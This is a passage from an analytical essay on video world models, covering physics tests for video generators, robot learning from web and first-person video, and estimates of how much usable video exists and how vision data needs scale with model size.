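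Repeated sampling can also raise a model's score. Each run of a diffusion model produces a different clip, so a single clip shows only one of the model's likely outputs. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, generated 16 clips for each Physics-IQ scene and used V-JEPA 2 to choose the one with the lowest surprise score. With the original scoring and a single starting image, this raised Sora 2 from 42.3% to 46.4% and MAGI-1 from 29.8% to 36.6%. Nearly all of MAGI-1's improvement was in timing. Its clips already had movement in about the right places, and the selected clips had it at about the right time.

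Part of the problem is that generators often produce a worse clip than they could. Using V-JEPA 2 to choose among clips gave modest gains, but these don't show that the generator had learned the physics. If its clips vary at random, some will be right by chance, and V-JEPA 2 can raise the score by picking them out. Choosing with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL barely changed the scores, and choosing with the older Qwen2.5-VL lowered them. *GEOPHYS* (2026) also tests selection from 16 clips, and compares each method with an oracle that picks the closest match to the real film. That comparison shows how good the best available clip is, but some of those clips will be good only by chance.

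It is also unclear what the selection methods detect. Yuan and colleagues favour clips that closely match V-JEPA 2's predictions from the preceding frames. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* does nearly the reverse, favouring the clip whose internal state has moved furthest from a forecast made from the opening frame. Both methods raise the scores. They don't contradict each other, because they use different forecasts, but at least one probably works by detecting something that merely correlates with accuracy, such as how much happens in the clip.

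The Physical Registry offers a more direct test of whether generators lack knowledge or fail to use it. It adds extra tokens to a generator, fills them with a JEPA model's forecast of how the scene will develop, and trains them to match the features of what actually happens. The generator can then use the forecast as it produces the video. With 0.45% more parameters, Cosmos 3 Nano gained 6.3 points when generating video from a single picture and slightly outscored the model four times its size.

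The gain seems to depend heavily on where the forecast goes. In the experiment with the centre-camera clips, training the ordinary video tokens to match JEPA features added only 0.5 points, while the separate tokens added 9.9. This is probably because it is hard for a generator to track how a scene will develop in the same tokens it uses to draw it. But the forecast came from another model, so the gain shows that a generator can use physical predictions, not that it already had them. That other model had also learned from video, though not by generating frames.

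### Why a plausible clip proves little

*Can World Simulators Reason?* says that Veo 3's clips of a basketball bouncing downstairs respect gravity and conserve momentum. Nobody can confirm conservation of momentum by watching, because the ball's momentum changes at every bounce and what it loses goes into the stairs. The internet also has plenty of footage of balls on stairs, so a model that copied the most similar clip would do well.

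The prompt can also reveal the outcome being tested. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, the model may have predicted the fall or may have followed a prompt that described it. If the prompt says "the apple falls", the test only measures whether the model can depict what the text describes.

Testing whether a model has learned a physical law requires changing the conditions and checking how the outcome changes. An apple takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre and 0.64 seconds to fall two. At 24 frames a second, the difference is four or five frames, which is easy to measure but hard to notice. A model that had learned how gravity works would get both times right, including for a blue apple or a purple cube. A model that copied a typical fall might use the same time for both heights, even though each clip would look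 fine on its own.

Rädsch and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark, Morpheus, that comes close to this. It tracks objects in generated videos and checks whether their paths obey the equations of motion and conserve quantities such as energy. It works only for objects a program can follow, which rules out splashes and smoke. Physics-IQ covers those, but it compares each clip with a single filmed outcome. A test with both strengths would use films of the same experiment run with many starting heights and speeds, and check whether the generated outcomes change in the same way as the real ones.

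## Robots and agents trained on video

Robot trials are a good test of whether what a model learns from video is useful. People can overlook a physical error in a generated clip, but a robot that acts on a bad prediction can fail at its task, for example by dropping a cup. Training robots on video is difficult because they need motor commands, which ordinary video doesn't record.

Researchers can work around this in three ways. They can infer actions from the changes between frames. They can train a model on ordinary video, teach it the effects of actions from a small set of robot recordings, and use its predictions to plan. Or they can film people from a first-person view, track their hands, and use the hand movements in place of the missing commands.

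### Inferring the actions

Genie, a Google DeepMind model from 2024, is the best-known example of inferring actions. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, an encoder first learns to compress frames into features. Two more networks then train together. One compares consecutive frames and picks a code for whatever changed, and the other predicts the next features from the current ones and that code:

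next features = F(current features, action code)

The code has to be small, because a large one could contain the whole next frame and make the prediction trivial. With few codes available, each comes to represent a common change, such as a character jumping. After training, a person can choose the codes directly and play inside the generated scene, which in Genie looks like a two-dimensional platform game.

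A platform game suits this method because most of what changes on the screen follows from the player's choices. In a kitchen video, the code may also have to account for a shaking camera or a passing cat, and nothing forces the model to separate those from the hand's movements. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) claims that such models can already replace hand-written physics programs in worlds with clear visual regularities. That claim is too strong, because a scene can respond to a player's choices while its objects move in physically wrong ways.

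### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues combined about 1.7 million hours of web video, nearly all of it from YouTube, with less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They sampled the tutorial videos so heavily that these made up more of the training data than a general video collection about twelve times as large.

The robot recordings came from Droid, a public dataset of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The clips last about four seconds and include failed attempts. A model trained only on successes would have no examples of what happens after a poor grip. Each action is seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it turns, and one for how much it opens or closes.

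To plan, the system compares its predictions with a picture of the goal:

distance = | predicted features after the action − features of the goal picture |

A program draws 800 possible actions, keeps those with the smallest distances, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then carries out the resulting action, moving at most about 13 centimetres, and the system plans again from a new camera image. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan. To have the arm pick up and place an object, people supplied three goal pictures, showing the object gripped, near its destination and in place. The arm had up to 18 actions to complete the task, which would take nearly five minutes to plan.

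Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo and Cosmos. Octo was pretrained on over a million robot recordings and then trained on all of Droid. Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, had been trained on 20 million hours of video before they trained it on Droid. They tested Cosmos in only one laboratory. The figures are success rates in percent.

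| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 | 60 | not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 | 70 | not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 | 50 | 0 |

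These results are good for 62 hours of robot data, but imprecise. Each average across the two laboratories covers 20 trials, so a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one. People supplied three goal pictures for the longer task and one for the shorter task, and this help probably mattered a great deal.

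Cosmos did worse despite training on over ten times as much video. But it is so slow that Assran and colleagues had it evaluate only 80 candidate actions per round, and planning each action still took four minutes. Its failures may therefore come from too little search rather than poor predictions.

Both of the other systems also differ from V-JEPA 2 in design, so neither comparison measures what the web video contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same system with an encoder that had never trained on web video. The trials do show that a robot can plan without language pretraining, since V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from images and video alone.

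Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The system also can't yet plan a long task without pictures of the intermediate stages, because its prediction errors build up over several steps.

### Treating people as another kind of robot

First-person footage makes it possible to recover something close to a robot's commands. Software estimates where the camera and the wearer's hands are in three dimensions. The hand's path then serves as the path of a robot's gripper, and the gap between thumb and index finger can show how far the gripper should open:

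openness = (gap − closed gap) ÷ (open gap − closed gap)

If a person's fingertips are 1 centimetre apart when closed and 11 when open, a gap of 6 centimetres counts as half open.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this approach at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, but did not estimate the gripper's opening from the footage. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model further trained to output robot movements. The researchers adapted the company's own model, π0.5, to each task with recordings from robots doing similar things. They also trained one version on a few hours of footage of people doing the exact task in the test.

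| Task | Hours of human footage | Robot data only | With human footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new kitchen | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in a new home | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table with new objects | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 5 | 57% | 78% |

These are large gains from 14 hours of footage, but the robot mostly learned what to do in an unfamiliar setting. For example, it could already pick up eggs, and the human footage showed which carton each colour belonged in. The footage was also very different from ordinary video, because people repeated each task for the camera and tried to keep their hands in view.

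The gains depended on earlier training with robot data. When Kareer and colleagues started from a vision-language model with no robot pretraining, or used only a quarter of the variety in their robot data, the human footage didn't help. On the dresser task, it still didn't help at half the variety and may have done harm. Compared with a similar amount of data from the target robot itself, human footage was about equally useful for the egg and dresser tasks but clearly worse for clearing the table. On that task, it helped in much the same way as 7.45 hours of recordings from a different robot.

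### How success grows with hours of footage

Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA used far more footage in *EgoScale* (2026). They trained a vision-language-action model on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video with tracked hands, then adapted it to a robot with two five-fingered hands. The robot's tasks included rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. Most tasks used 100 robot demonstrations each.

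The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of footage to 0.71 with 20,000. That isn't a success rate, since a robot that rolls up the shirt but never puts it in the basket scores 0.8. Zheng and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's error in predicting human hand movements:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, dropping by about 0.002 with each doubling of the footage. The fit is nearly perfect, but it is based on five points, and the curve must flatten before three million hours, where the formula would give an error of zero.

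The full training method raised the average success rate by 54% over a model without pretraining. That method included an extra stage with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings from matching scenes, so the gain can't all be attributed to the large-scale human video. After that stage, the robot could fold a shirt in 88% of trials with only one robot demonstration, plus 100 human ones. Without either the large-scale video or the matching recordings, it failed.

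Developers ran and scored these trials themselves, and someone has to decide whether a shirt is properly folded. A simulated benchmark scores every attempt by the same rule, so its results are easier to compare, although its physics is only an approximation. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, used one called RoboTwin, which has 50 two-armed tasks on a tabletop. Their model is a world-action model, which predicts future frames and actions together. They started from the video generator Wan2.2, trained it on first-person footage, and then adapted it with 50 demonstrations per task. These are the success rates in scenes that differ from the demonstrations:

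| Hours of first-person footage | New backgrounds and table surfaces | New lighting, clutter and table height as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The first 100 hours added 20 points in the middle column, nearly as much as the next 49,900 hours. In the last column, success rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase beyond the first 100 hours. If that trend held, another tenfold increase, to half a million hours, would raise success to only about 51%.

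Part of this growth may come from extra computation. Ma, Li and colleagues processed 16 times as many clips per training step for the largest dataset as for the smallest. They did this because more training on the small datasets soon stopped helping, and they compared each dataset at its best point in training. They chose that point using the test scores, separately for each kind of scene, so the absolute figures are probably a little high.

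When the scene matched the demonstrations, footage made almost no difference. The model scored 87.9% without it and between 87.4% and 89.0% with it. Another version of the model improved in familiar scenes, from 69.5% to 80.0%, but it too gained much more in changed ones. So the footage mainly helped the robot handle changes to the scene, such as a new tablecloth. This is useful, but it is different from learning how objects respond to a push.

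Trials on a real robot showed the same pattern. Across four tasks, including folding towels and tidying a desk, training on first-person footage raised the success rate from 57.5% to 87.5% in the familiar setting. With a different tablecloth or different lighting, successes rose from 1 to 27 out of 40 attempts.

The gain was smaller when robots had to do new tasks without any demonstrations. Ma, Li and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human footage to 14,600 hours of robot data, and average success on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%.

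### Which movements carry over

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found weaker effects in *EgoStudy*. They varied the human footage from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. They did this for two models, one built on a vision-language model and the other on a video generator.

Training on all the footage reduced the error in predicting where a real robot's wrist would move by 20.2% for the language-based model and 18.8% for the video-based one. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position didn't consistently fall. Yuan, Guo and colleagues suspect that finer movements don't carry over because human and robot hands differ too much and hand tracking is too inaccurate.

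In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the language-based model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the video-based one. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so the gains are 13 and 14 extra successes. Either gain could be luck, although it is mildly reassuring that both models improved.

The two models also allow a rough comparison of language and video as starting points. The video-based model scored 1.6 points higher, but its backbone has 14 billion parameters and the other's has 4 billion. With such a large difference in size, so small a lead is no evidence that video is the better starting point. The video generator had also learned to follow written prompts, so its training included language too.

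Variety had a much clearer effect. The wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times higher when the human footage came from a single dataset instead of a mixture of similar length. Ma, Li and colleagues also found that variety helped when they compared small datasets covering 2,288 tasks with others of the same length covering far fewer. Their fitted curves imply that, against new backgrounds, 100 varied hours gave a success rate about eight points higher than 100 hours of only 62 tasks.

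In *EgoStudy*, cutting each caption to one verb and one noun made the predicted movements less accurate, so the language attached to first-person footage also contributes to its value.

### Video without the hand labels

The most important test in *Open-HumanWAM* of the claim that watching video is enough was training a model without having it predict hand movements. Ma, Li and colleagues trained this model to predict only the frames of 1,000 hours of first-person footage. They trained other models to predict the frames of the same footage and also the hand movements in half or all of it.

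| Training on the same footage | Familiar scenes | New backgrounds | All conditions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 70.4% | 13.0% | 3.6% |
| Frames, with hand movements for half | 75.2% | 34.8% | 16.3% |

In familiar scenes, training on frames alone barely improved results, since the same design reached 69.5% without any first-person footage. In changed scenes, more training on frames didn't help either, but the models that predicted hand movements kept improving.

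This is strong evidence that hand tracking accounts for much of the benefit, but it doesn't show that unlabelled video is useless. The model was built on Wan2.2, which had already learned from a large amount of video, so it may have had little left to gain from predicting more frames. The part of the network that chooses actions also had no access to the predicted frames. In a later test, letting it use them raised the success rate against new backgrounds from 46.4% to 58.1%. Ma, Li and colleagues ran the frames-only comparison without that change, so it may understate how much video prediction can help.

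### Human hours against robot hours

An hour of human footage costs far less than an hour of robot data, because nobody needs to buy, operate or repair a robot. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether human footage is as useful for training as robot data. They trained copies of the same world-action model on equal amounts of each, up to 5,000 hours, and adapted them to 15 robot tasks.

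The error in predicting robot movements on 25 other tasks kept falling as human footage was added, from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, but the improvement stalled as robot data was added. According to the abstract, human footage gave a 24% lower error "with the same amount of pretraining data", which sounds like a comparison with robot data. In the results, however, 24% is the advantage over a model with no such pretraining.

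*Open-HumanWAM* repeated the comparison, measuring success rates in simulation. At 100 hours, robot data was slightly better in changed scenes. From 500 hours on, human footage was better throughout. Against new backgrounds, 5,000 hours of human footage gave a success rate of 52.3%, compared with 45.6% for the same amount of robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human footage gave 48.2%.

This result is more consistent with Kareer and colleagues' than it first appears. Their robot data came from the target robot doing the target task, and other data is unlikely to work better. The robot data in *Open-HumanWAM* came from several collections with a limited range of tasks and rooms, so the human footage was more varied. The human footage did not replace robot data altogether, because every model still needed demonstrations from the robot it would control.

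### Practising inside generated worlds

If a video model can show the results of an agent's actions, the agent can practise in a generated scene instead of a real one. Google DeepMind tried this with Genie 3, a successor to Genie that generates realistic scenes. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised tasks in generated urban settings, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. After this practice, the agent also did better on most of the tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in generated natural settings where it hadn't practised.

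The researchers call this a preliminary example. It is evidence that practice in one kind of generated scene can help in another. But Genie 3 generated both kinds, and an agent could learn habits that work only in its scenes. The tasks were also mainly navigation, so an agent could do well without handling objects.

Training a robot this way is riskier, because the robot can learn to exploit errors in the generated world. *GeniWorld* (2026) compares ways of specifying a robot's movement to a video model. In unfamiliar scenes, giving the movement as numbers produced inaccurate robot motion. Drawing the arm as a skeleton often made objects rise with the gripper even though it wasn't touching them. A robot that practised in such a world could be rewarded for grips that would fail on real objects.

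There is still little evidence that agents can carry skills from generated worlds into the physical one. A convincing trial would train one robot in a generated kitchen and an identical robot in an ordinary simulator, then have someone who doesn't know how each was trained score both in a real kitchen.

### Force, touch and one's own mistakes

To lift a milk carton, a robot has to squeeze it hard enough to keep it from slipping. Video of a person lifting the carton gives only indirect clues to its weight, such as a bent wrist or a slower lift. Cameras don't record the pressure on the person's fingertips or the first slight movement of the carton against the skin.

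Some of the failures above are what one would expect from this gap. When Zheng and colleagues removed finger movements from the human training data and kept only the wrist's path, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Adding the fingers' positions helped a lot, but positions don't show how much force the fingers apply. Kareer and colleagues didn't try to estimate how far people's hands were open while holding things, because it was too hard to judge from the footage. Their robot learned its grip from robot data instead.

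Footage of people also can't show a robot the results of its own mistakes. Someone who has poured tea for years rarely misses the cup, so a robot can learn little from watching them about how to recover from a miss. A robot with stiffer fingers and a slower arm will miss in ways that no person does, and it has to make some of those mistakes itself before it can learn to correct them.

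## How much video exists and how much models would need

V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 1.7 million hours of web video, and the robot experiments used at most 50,000 hours of first-person footage. YouTube alone holds more than two billion hours. Whether that is enough depends on how much of it developers can use and how quickly a model's need for visual data grows with its size.

### Counting video in tokens

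Villalobos and colleagues estimated the web's stock of video as well as its text, and got 1,350 trillion tokens. They started from YouTube's statement that people upload 500 hours of video a minute, assumed that this rate had held for ten years, and divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic:

500 hours × 525,600 minutes a year × 10 years ÷ 0.07 ≈ 37.5 billion hours

To express the amount of video in text tokens, Villalobos and colleagues counted each second of video as one image and each image as about 30 tokens. They got 30 by taking the geometric mean of two figures. An earlier study had estimated that an image holds at least as much information as three text tokens, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image.

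Their published total doesn't follow from these inputs. At 30 tokens a second, 37.5 billion hours comes to about 4,050 trillion tokens, three times their figure. A rate of 10 tokens a second gives 1,350 trillion, almost exactly their total, so they probably made a mistake somewhere. At the stated 30 tokens a second, the published total corresponds to only 12.5 billion hours.

The choice of encoder matters even more than the slip. Tong and colleagues used 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second. At that rate, 12.5 billion hours would be about 11,500 trillion tokens. Here is the larger figure, 37.5 billion hours, counted in several ways:

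| What is counted | Tokens per second | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken words only, at most | 5 | 680 trillion |
| Rate that reproduces the published total | 10 | 1,350 trillion |
| Rate that Villalobos and colleagues state | 30 | 4,050 trillion |
| Tong and colleagues' frames | 256 | 34,600 trillion |
| V-JEPA's patches, at 5.33 frames per second | 523 | 70,600 trillion |

Token counts for the same footage differ a hundredfold. Doubling the frame rate can double the count without adding any video, so an estimate of the video stock in tokens is of little use unless the encoder and frame rate are also given.

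People also confuse the number of tokens a model has to process with the amount of text those tokens could replace. The 30 tokens a second in the Epoch AI estimate is a guess about how much text video could replace, which only training experiments can measure. In Tong and colleagues' runs, adding 520 billion tokens of plain video barely changed how well the model predicted text. Video could therefore replace almost no text for a model that writes, although it was more useful than text for predicting the view from a moving robot.

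Villalobos and colleagues concluded that video wouldn't change their forecast much. They may be right, but their token count isn't enough to show it. By a similar count, astronomy and genomics hold about 10^18 tokens, a thousand times more than text, images and video. They don't rely on that data either, because it is noisy and extremely repetitive.

### How big YouTube is

Researchers can estimate the number of videos on YouTube without the company's help. Every video has an 11-character code, which represents a 64-bit number, so there are about 1.8×10^19 possible codes. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, searched for random codes and counted how often they found a video. YouTube's search engine ignores capital letters, so one search covers many codes at once. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, reports that each search covered roughly 32,000 codes and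 that about one search in 50,000 found something:

1.8×10^19 ÷ (32,000 × 50,000) ≈ 11 billion videos

Those inputs are rounded, and the team's own estimate at the time was 13.3 billion videos. Its estimate for 2022 was more than nine billion, according to Mind Matters' *Researchers reveal some closely guarded YouTube secrets*.

Later figures fit this fairly well. For its twentieth birthday in 2025, YouTube announced that people had uploaded over 20 billion videos and were adding more than 20 million a day. The research firm Omdia counted 29 billion at the end of that year, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). Going from 13.3 billion to 29 billion in two years takes about 21 million new videos a day. (YouTube's figure may include videos that their owners have since deleted or made private, while random sampling finds only public ones.)

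For training, hours matter more than the number of videos. Omdia estimates that YouTube holds 280,000 years of video, or about 2.45 billion hours, an average of five minutes per video. Uploads at 500 hours a minute for ten years would total 2.63 billion hours. The similar totals support the estimate, but Omdia may have started from the same upload rate, and Cyprus Mail doesn't describe Omdia's method.

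The estimate for YouTube looks sound, but dividing it by 7% to cover the rest of the internet is doubtful. This step multiplies the total by about 14 and assumes that a site's share of video matches its share of traffic, although people also use the internet for email, shopping and news. The same kind of calculation, applied to hidden text, gave answers that differed by a factor of 20. Villalobos and colleagues themselves find it hard to argue that other platforms have more varied and useful video than YouTube. If those platforms don't, the useful total is at most about 5 billion hours rather than 37.5 billion.

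YouTube's 2.45 billion hours of video come to about 2,260 trillion tokens with Tong and colleagues' encoder, or 265 trillion at 30 tokens per second. The lower figure is less than Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of text.

The supply of recorded video grows slowly, although Tong and colleagues describe the visual world as an "endless stream of signal". People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 263 million hours a year. That is about 11% of Omdia's total, close to the upper estimate for the growth of text. But video has room to expand. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the seven billion image sensors made in 2020 could together record 2×10^17 seconds of video in a year, over a thousand times the current stock. Most of that footage would be of little use, because the cameras would usually be in pockets, but no comparable machine can produce human writing.

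### What the footage shows

A lot of YouTube is poor material for learning how objects behave. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) lists manipulated still photos, recorded Zoom meetings, class lectures and three-second clips of ceremonies among the videos in its random sample. In a subsample that the researchers watched and sorted by hand, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games.

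A model can learn from game footage how a view changes as a player moves, and Genie learned to infer actions from platform games. But objects in a game follow the rules its programmers wrote, which can differ from real physics. A character may jump three times its own height, and a crate may have weight only in scenes where the plot requires someone to push it.

Those shares count videos rather than hours, so a one-hour game recording counts the same as a three-second clip. They are also out of date, because the researchers collected the sample in 2022 and, by Omdia's count, about two thirds of today's videos were uploaded after that. Omdia says Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, now make up over 90% of new uploads. A short clip can show a fall or spill well, but it is less useful for learning that an object stays where someone left it ten minutes earlier.

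Static footage inflates a token count in a way that has no close parallel in text. With Tong and colleagues' encoder, an hour of a lecturer at a whiteboard yields 921,600 tokens, the same as an hour of cooking. Duplicates also inflate the count, for example when many people upload the same football goal or reuse the same piece of music with a still picture. If 20% of YouTube's hours were usable, which is the middle value for web text, about 490 million hours would remain, or 450 trillion tokens. The true share for video could easily be several times higher or lower.

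Omdia also says AI is one cause of YouTube's recent growth, but doesn't give the share of AI-made clips. Generated clips are worse for learning physics than most other junk video, because they look like recordings but contain errors. A model trained on them could learn that candles appear from nowhere. Developers can avoid most of this by using older uploads, as they can with text, but they would lose a large part of the supply because so many videos are recent.

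### Who can use it

Google owns YouTube and has the video files on its own servers. Daoud Jackson, an analyst at Omdia, told Cyprus Mail that YouTube's content is the backbone of Gemini's video training data. Jackson is an outsider, but it would be surprising if Google made no use of these videos.

Everyone else has to download video, license it or film it. Downloading is technically easy with free software, and Meta's researchers used YouTube footage in several of the studies above, but getting permission is harder. For *TubeCensus*, Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) built a list of YouTube channels entirely from copies in the Internet Archive, partly because YouTube's terms of use would apply to data collected from its own servers. YouTube's official interface for researchers also has strict daily limits and provides no full list of channels.

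Access seems to be tightening even for people who want only statistics. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues run a website that publishes regular estimates from random samples of YouTube. In *TubeStats and TokStats* (2026), they report that recent changes to YouTube's access policies are interfering with their sampling, and that they are looking for workarounds. If they don't find any, outside estimates of how much video exists will go out of date.

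Licensing video directly from the people who made it would require agreements with an enormous number of owners. Eggleston and colleagues found at least 106 million channels, which they estimate account for only 30% to 36% of YouTube's videos. A developer could license a lot of popular content through a few large media companies, but a video's popularity has little to do with how useful it is for learning physics. According to Omdia, the top 1% of videos get 91% of the viewing time, and music videos account for a third of all viewing. Professional footage tends to be heavily edited, and a cut every few seconds removes the continuous motion that a world model needs, so a model may well learn more from a shaky clip of a dog knocking over a bucket that only 40 people have watched.

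Developers can also pay people to record themselves, as robotics researchers do to get footage with clear views of the hands. The 50,000 hours in *Open-HumanWAM* come to about 46 billion tokens at Tong and colleagues' rate, or 0.002% of YouTube. If such footage cost $20 an hour in all, which is only a guess, a million hours would cost $20 million, which a large company could easily afford. Matching YouTube would cost $49 billion. Commissioning footage is therefore a realistic way to get the particular video a robot needs, but replacing the web's video like this would be very expensive.

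### How the need for visual data grows

Tong and colleagues estimated how much visual data a model should have at each size. They set several compute budgets, trained models of different sizes within each, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss. The number of tokens follows from the size, because compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Repeating this at each budget shows how the best number of tokens grows with compute:

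best text tokens ∝ compute^0.53

best vision tokens ∝ compute^0.63

The text exponent is close to the Chinchilla result, in which data and model size grow equally. For vision, more of each increase in compute should go to data.

The difference between the data exponents, 0.53 for text and 0.63 for vision, matters more as a model trained on both gets larger. The best model size grows as compute^0.47 for text and compute^0.37 for vision, so the tokens needed for a model with N parameters grow as N^(0.53/0.47), or N^1.13, for text and N^(0.63/0.37), or N^1.70, for vision. The need for vision data relative to text therefore grows as N^0.57. It rises 14-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion.

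To see what this means in tokens, assume that a model of 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens of each kind:

| Parameters | Text tokens | Vision tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| 100 billion | 3.6 trillion | 50 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 48 trillion | 2,500 trillion |

The last figure, 2,500 trillion tokens, is about 2.7 billion hours of video with Tong and colleagues' encoder, slightly more than everything on YouTube. If these exponents hold, video could run short too. Training a trillion parameters on that many tokens would take about 1.5×10^28 FLOP, nearly all of it for vision. That is 30% of the compute Epoch AI expects a model trained on the whole effective stock of text to need. Tong and colleagues conclude that a developer must either give the model too little visual data or use far too much compute on text.

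The estimate of 2,500 trillion tokens is very uncertain. It assumes a starting value of 20 billion tokens, and if the true value is 40 billion, every figure in the vision column doubles. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to the exponent. Using 0.61 instead of 0.63 gives about 1,000 trillion tokens, and using 0.65 gives nearly 7,500 trillion. Tong and colleagues compared finished models only up to about 10^21 FLOP, so the bottom row extends their trend by a factor of more than ten million.

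### What mixture of experts changes

Tong and colleagues repeated the analysis with mixture-of-experts models that had 16 times as many experts as each token used. The exponent for text rose to 0.59, while the exponent for vision rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. In these models, the relative need for vision data grows about 5-fold as the number of parameters each token uses increases from 1 billion to 100 billion, and about 10-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion.

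Their explanation is that language needs a lot of capacity and vision needs a lot of data. In an ordinary model, adding capacity increases the computation for every token, so the same compute budget covers fewer tokens. A mixture of experts adds capacity with almost no extra computation, which leaves more of the budget for tokens.

Tong and colleagues present this as harmonising the two kinds of data. It is not obviously good news for a developer worried about running out of text, because the gap narrows almost entirely through a greater need for text. Starting again from 20 billion tokens, a model that uses a trillion parameters per token would need about 415 trillion tokens of text instead of 48 trillion. The higher figure exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the entire effective stock of text. The starting point is again an assumption, and a mixture of experts might need a different one, but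 the direction of the change follows from the exponents.

### Evidence that vision needs no more than text

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) get a very different answer in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models, with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and audio per run, and fitted one formula to all the results. For both text and vision, the best model size and the best amount of data each grow as compute^0.50, so the need for vision data grows no faster than the need for text.

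If a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 vision tokens per parameter, as at the start of the table above, it needs 20 trillion tokens. At Tong and colleagues' rate, that is 22 million hours of video, which is less than 1% of YouTube and slightly more than the 20 million hours NVIDIA's Cosmos was trained on.

Khandelwal and colleagues are less encouraging about mixing the two. Their formula reduces the value of text according to vision's share of the training data:

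effective text = text tokens × exp(−0.558 × vision's share)

Adding 100 billion vision tokens to a trillion text tokens makes vision 9.1% of the mixture and reduces the value of the text by about 5%, as if about 50 billion text tokens had been removed. In an even mixture, the text loses nearly a quarter of its value and also shares the model's capacity with vision, as if the model had about 21% fewer parameters. Text reduces the value of vision data by a similar amount.

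The interference was worst when large amounts of vision and audio data were added late in training. When Khandelwal and colleagues took a model trained only on text and continued its training on a mixture with just 20% text, its text loss jumped far beyond what their formula predicted. The prediction held when the mixture was 80% text. A developer who runs out of text and switches to pictures could therefore damage the model's existing abilities.

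This seems to contradict Tong and colleagues, who found that plain video hardly affected text. The type of data may explain some of the conflict, because Khandelwal and colleagues used captioned images, which also did the most harm in Tong and colleagues' experiments. But the two groups do disagree about generating images. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their formula separately for describing images and for generating them, text helped with description but hurt generation, whereas Tong and colleagues found that text helped generation.

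### How often images can repeat

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured the value of training on the same images again. They used Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, but the constant, about 15 for text, came out at 1.00 for vision:

value in fresh passes = 1 + 1.00 × (1 − exp(−(passes − 1) ÷ 1.00))

| Pass | Value relative to fresh images |
|---|---|
| First | 100% |
| Second | 63% |
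| Third | 23% |
| Fifth | 3% |

According to the formula, repeating a set of images can never help more than training once on a set of new images twice as large. For text, the limit is 16 times as large. The raw results also show that repeated images help less than new ones. Five passes over 5 billion vision tokens did no better than one pass over 15 billion distinct ones, despite using two thirds more tokens in total.

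Khandelwal and colleagues advise developers to stop after about two passes over the same data, but their formula gives 2.6 in their own example of a model with 120 billion parameters and a trillion distinct vision tokens. The figure is higher because they treat vision, text and audio as equally important in that example. When fresh images aren't available, a third pass can still be the best use of the compute, even at 23% of full value.

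If this limit applied to video, repetition could at most double the supply, whereas Epoch AI multiplied the stock of text by three or four. But the limit may not apply so widely. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models overfit faster than ordinary ones even on repeated text, so some of the effect may come from the architecture. The training task probably matters too. A model that predicts image tokens in a fixed order gets the same exercise on every pass, whereas V-JEPA has different patches to fill in each time, and it learned well from 128 hours of video repeated about 2,000 times.

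### Why the two scaling laws disagree

Tong and colleagues and Khandelwal and colleagues both report on "vision", but they measured rather different things:

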